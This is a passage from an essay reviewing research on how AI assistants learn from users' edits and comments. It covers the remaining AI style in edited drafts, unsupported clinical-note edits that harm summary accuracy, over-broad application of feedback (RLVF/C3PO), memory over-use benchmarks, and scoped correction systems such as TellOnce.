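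Treating unedited text as approved is also risky. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (Baumler, Bao and colleagues, 2026), 81 people edited AI drafts of personal texts such as wedding vows and apologies. Editing moved the drafts towards each person's own style, as measured by a neural network, but the results were still closer to AI writing than to the same people's unaided writing. Participants nevertheless felt that the edited texts represented them just as well. They may not have noticed the remaining AI style, or may not have cared about it. They also reported correcting facts in about 31% of the documents, even though the study was about style, so a system that looked only for stylistic preferences would have misread some of their edits.

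Some edits depend on information the assistant never had. Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Feedback*, studied 30,000 patient visits for which an AI product had drafted clinical notes. They estimate that more than 45% of the notes clinicians edited contained at least one change that the AI's inputs did not support. A clinician might add a test result that arrived later, and a model trained on that edit could learn to invent test results. This problem resembles that of hidden causes in imitation learning, where more data of the same kind does not help.

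Jeong and colleagues split each revision into "atomic edits", the smallest changes with a single intent, and use a language model to label them. They tested this on hospital summaries with realistic but simulated edits, since real ones are not public. Training on all the edits made summaries more like those clinicians write, but less faithful to the patient's records. For one model, an accuracy rating fell from 3.39 to 1.94 out of 5. Removing the unsupported edits before training kept much of the improvement and mostly avoided the loss of accuracy.

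Separating personal preferences from general improvements was much harder. The labels matched the experts' majority view on only 13 of 25 edits, and the experts were unanimous on 16. An assistant should not be confident after one edit about which kind it is, since even experts who can read the whole document disagree.

### How far a written comment applies

A comment can clarify the reason for an edit. If the user writes "too formal" beside the paragraph in the customer email, the assistant can rule out length and the delivery date as the reason. But the assistant still does not know whether the criticism applies to that paragraph, the whole email, every email to that customer or everything the user writes.

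*RLVF* (Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2024) showed that models apply comments too widely even when the comment states its scope. One of its 100 comments asked the model to answer specific Python questions with code and no explanations. The researchers tested requests where the comment applied and others where it did not, including closely related ones such as whether Python or Julia is more popular for language processing.

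| Method | Followed the comment where it applied | Changed answers where it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Comment in the prompt | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Comment in the prompt, with reasoning about scope | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| C3PO | 0.56 | 0.15 |

Higher is better in the first column and lower in the second. C3PO, the researchers' own method, has GPT-4 write examples of requests inside and just outside the comment's scope. It trains the model to follow the comment on requests inside the scope and to keep its original answers on those just outside it and on unrelated requests. This works only if GPT-4 judges the scope correctly, and it would have to guess if the comment were just "too formal".

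Assistants that remember their users still over-apply what they remember. *OP-Bench* (2026) reports that models gave more attention to retrieved memories than to the user's current question, even after adjusting for length, and used memories indiscriminately. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) tests whether assistants that remember the right preference bring it up too often or in the wrong setting. For example, an assistant that had correctly learned to write informally to customers might also write a letter of condolence informally.

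Models can also fail to follow a correction that does apply. *TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) collected cases of users correcting a coding agent in real sessions, and built 19 new tasks where the same preferences applied. Across six models, agents satisfied 32% of the preference checks with no record of the corrections, 43% with a memory system that retrieved them, and 55% with all the corrections written as rules in the prompt. They satisfied 70% when each rule had an explicit scope and a check on the agent's work.

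The TellOnce system decides whether a correction applies to one task, one project or all tasks. It does not store corrections meant for one task as lasting rules, and it keeps a rule inactive if the rule's meaning or scope is unclear. *MindMemOS* (2026) describes a similar division into temporary, situation-specific and long-term corrections. In tests with simulated users, TellOnce had the fewest repeated violations of any method in all six combinations of model and benchmark. However, because it keeps rules with unclear scope inactive, a user who calls one customer email "too formal" might have to repeat the comment on the next, unless the assistant asks whether it applies to all customer emails.
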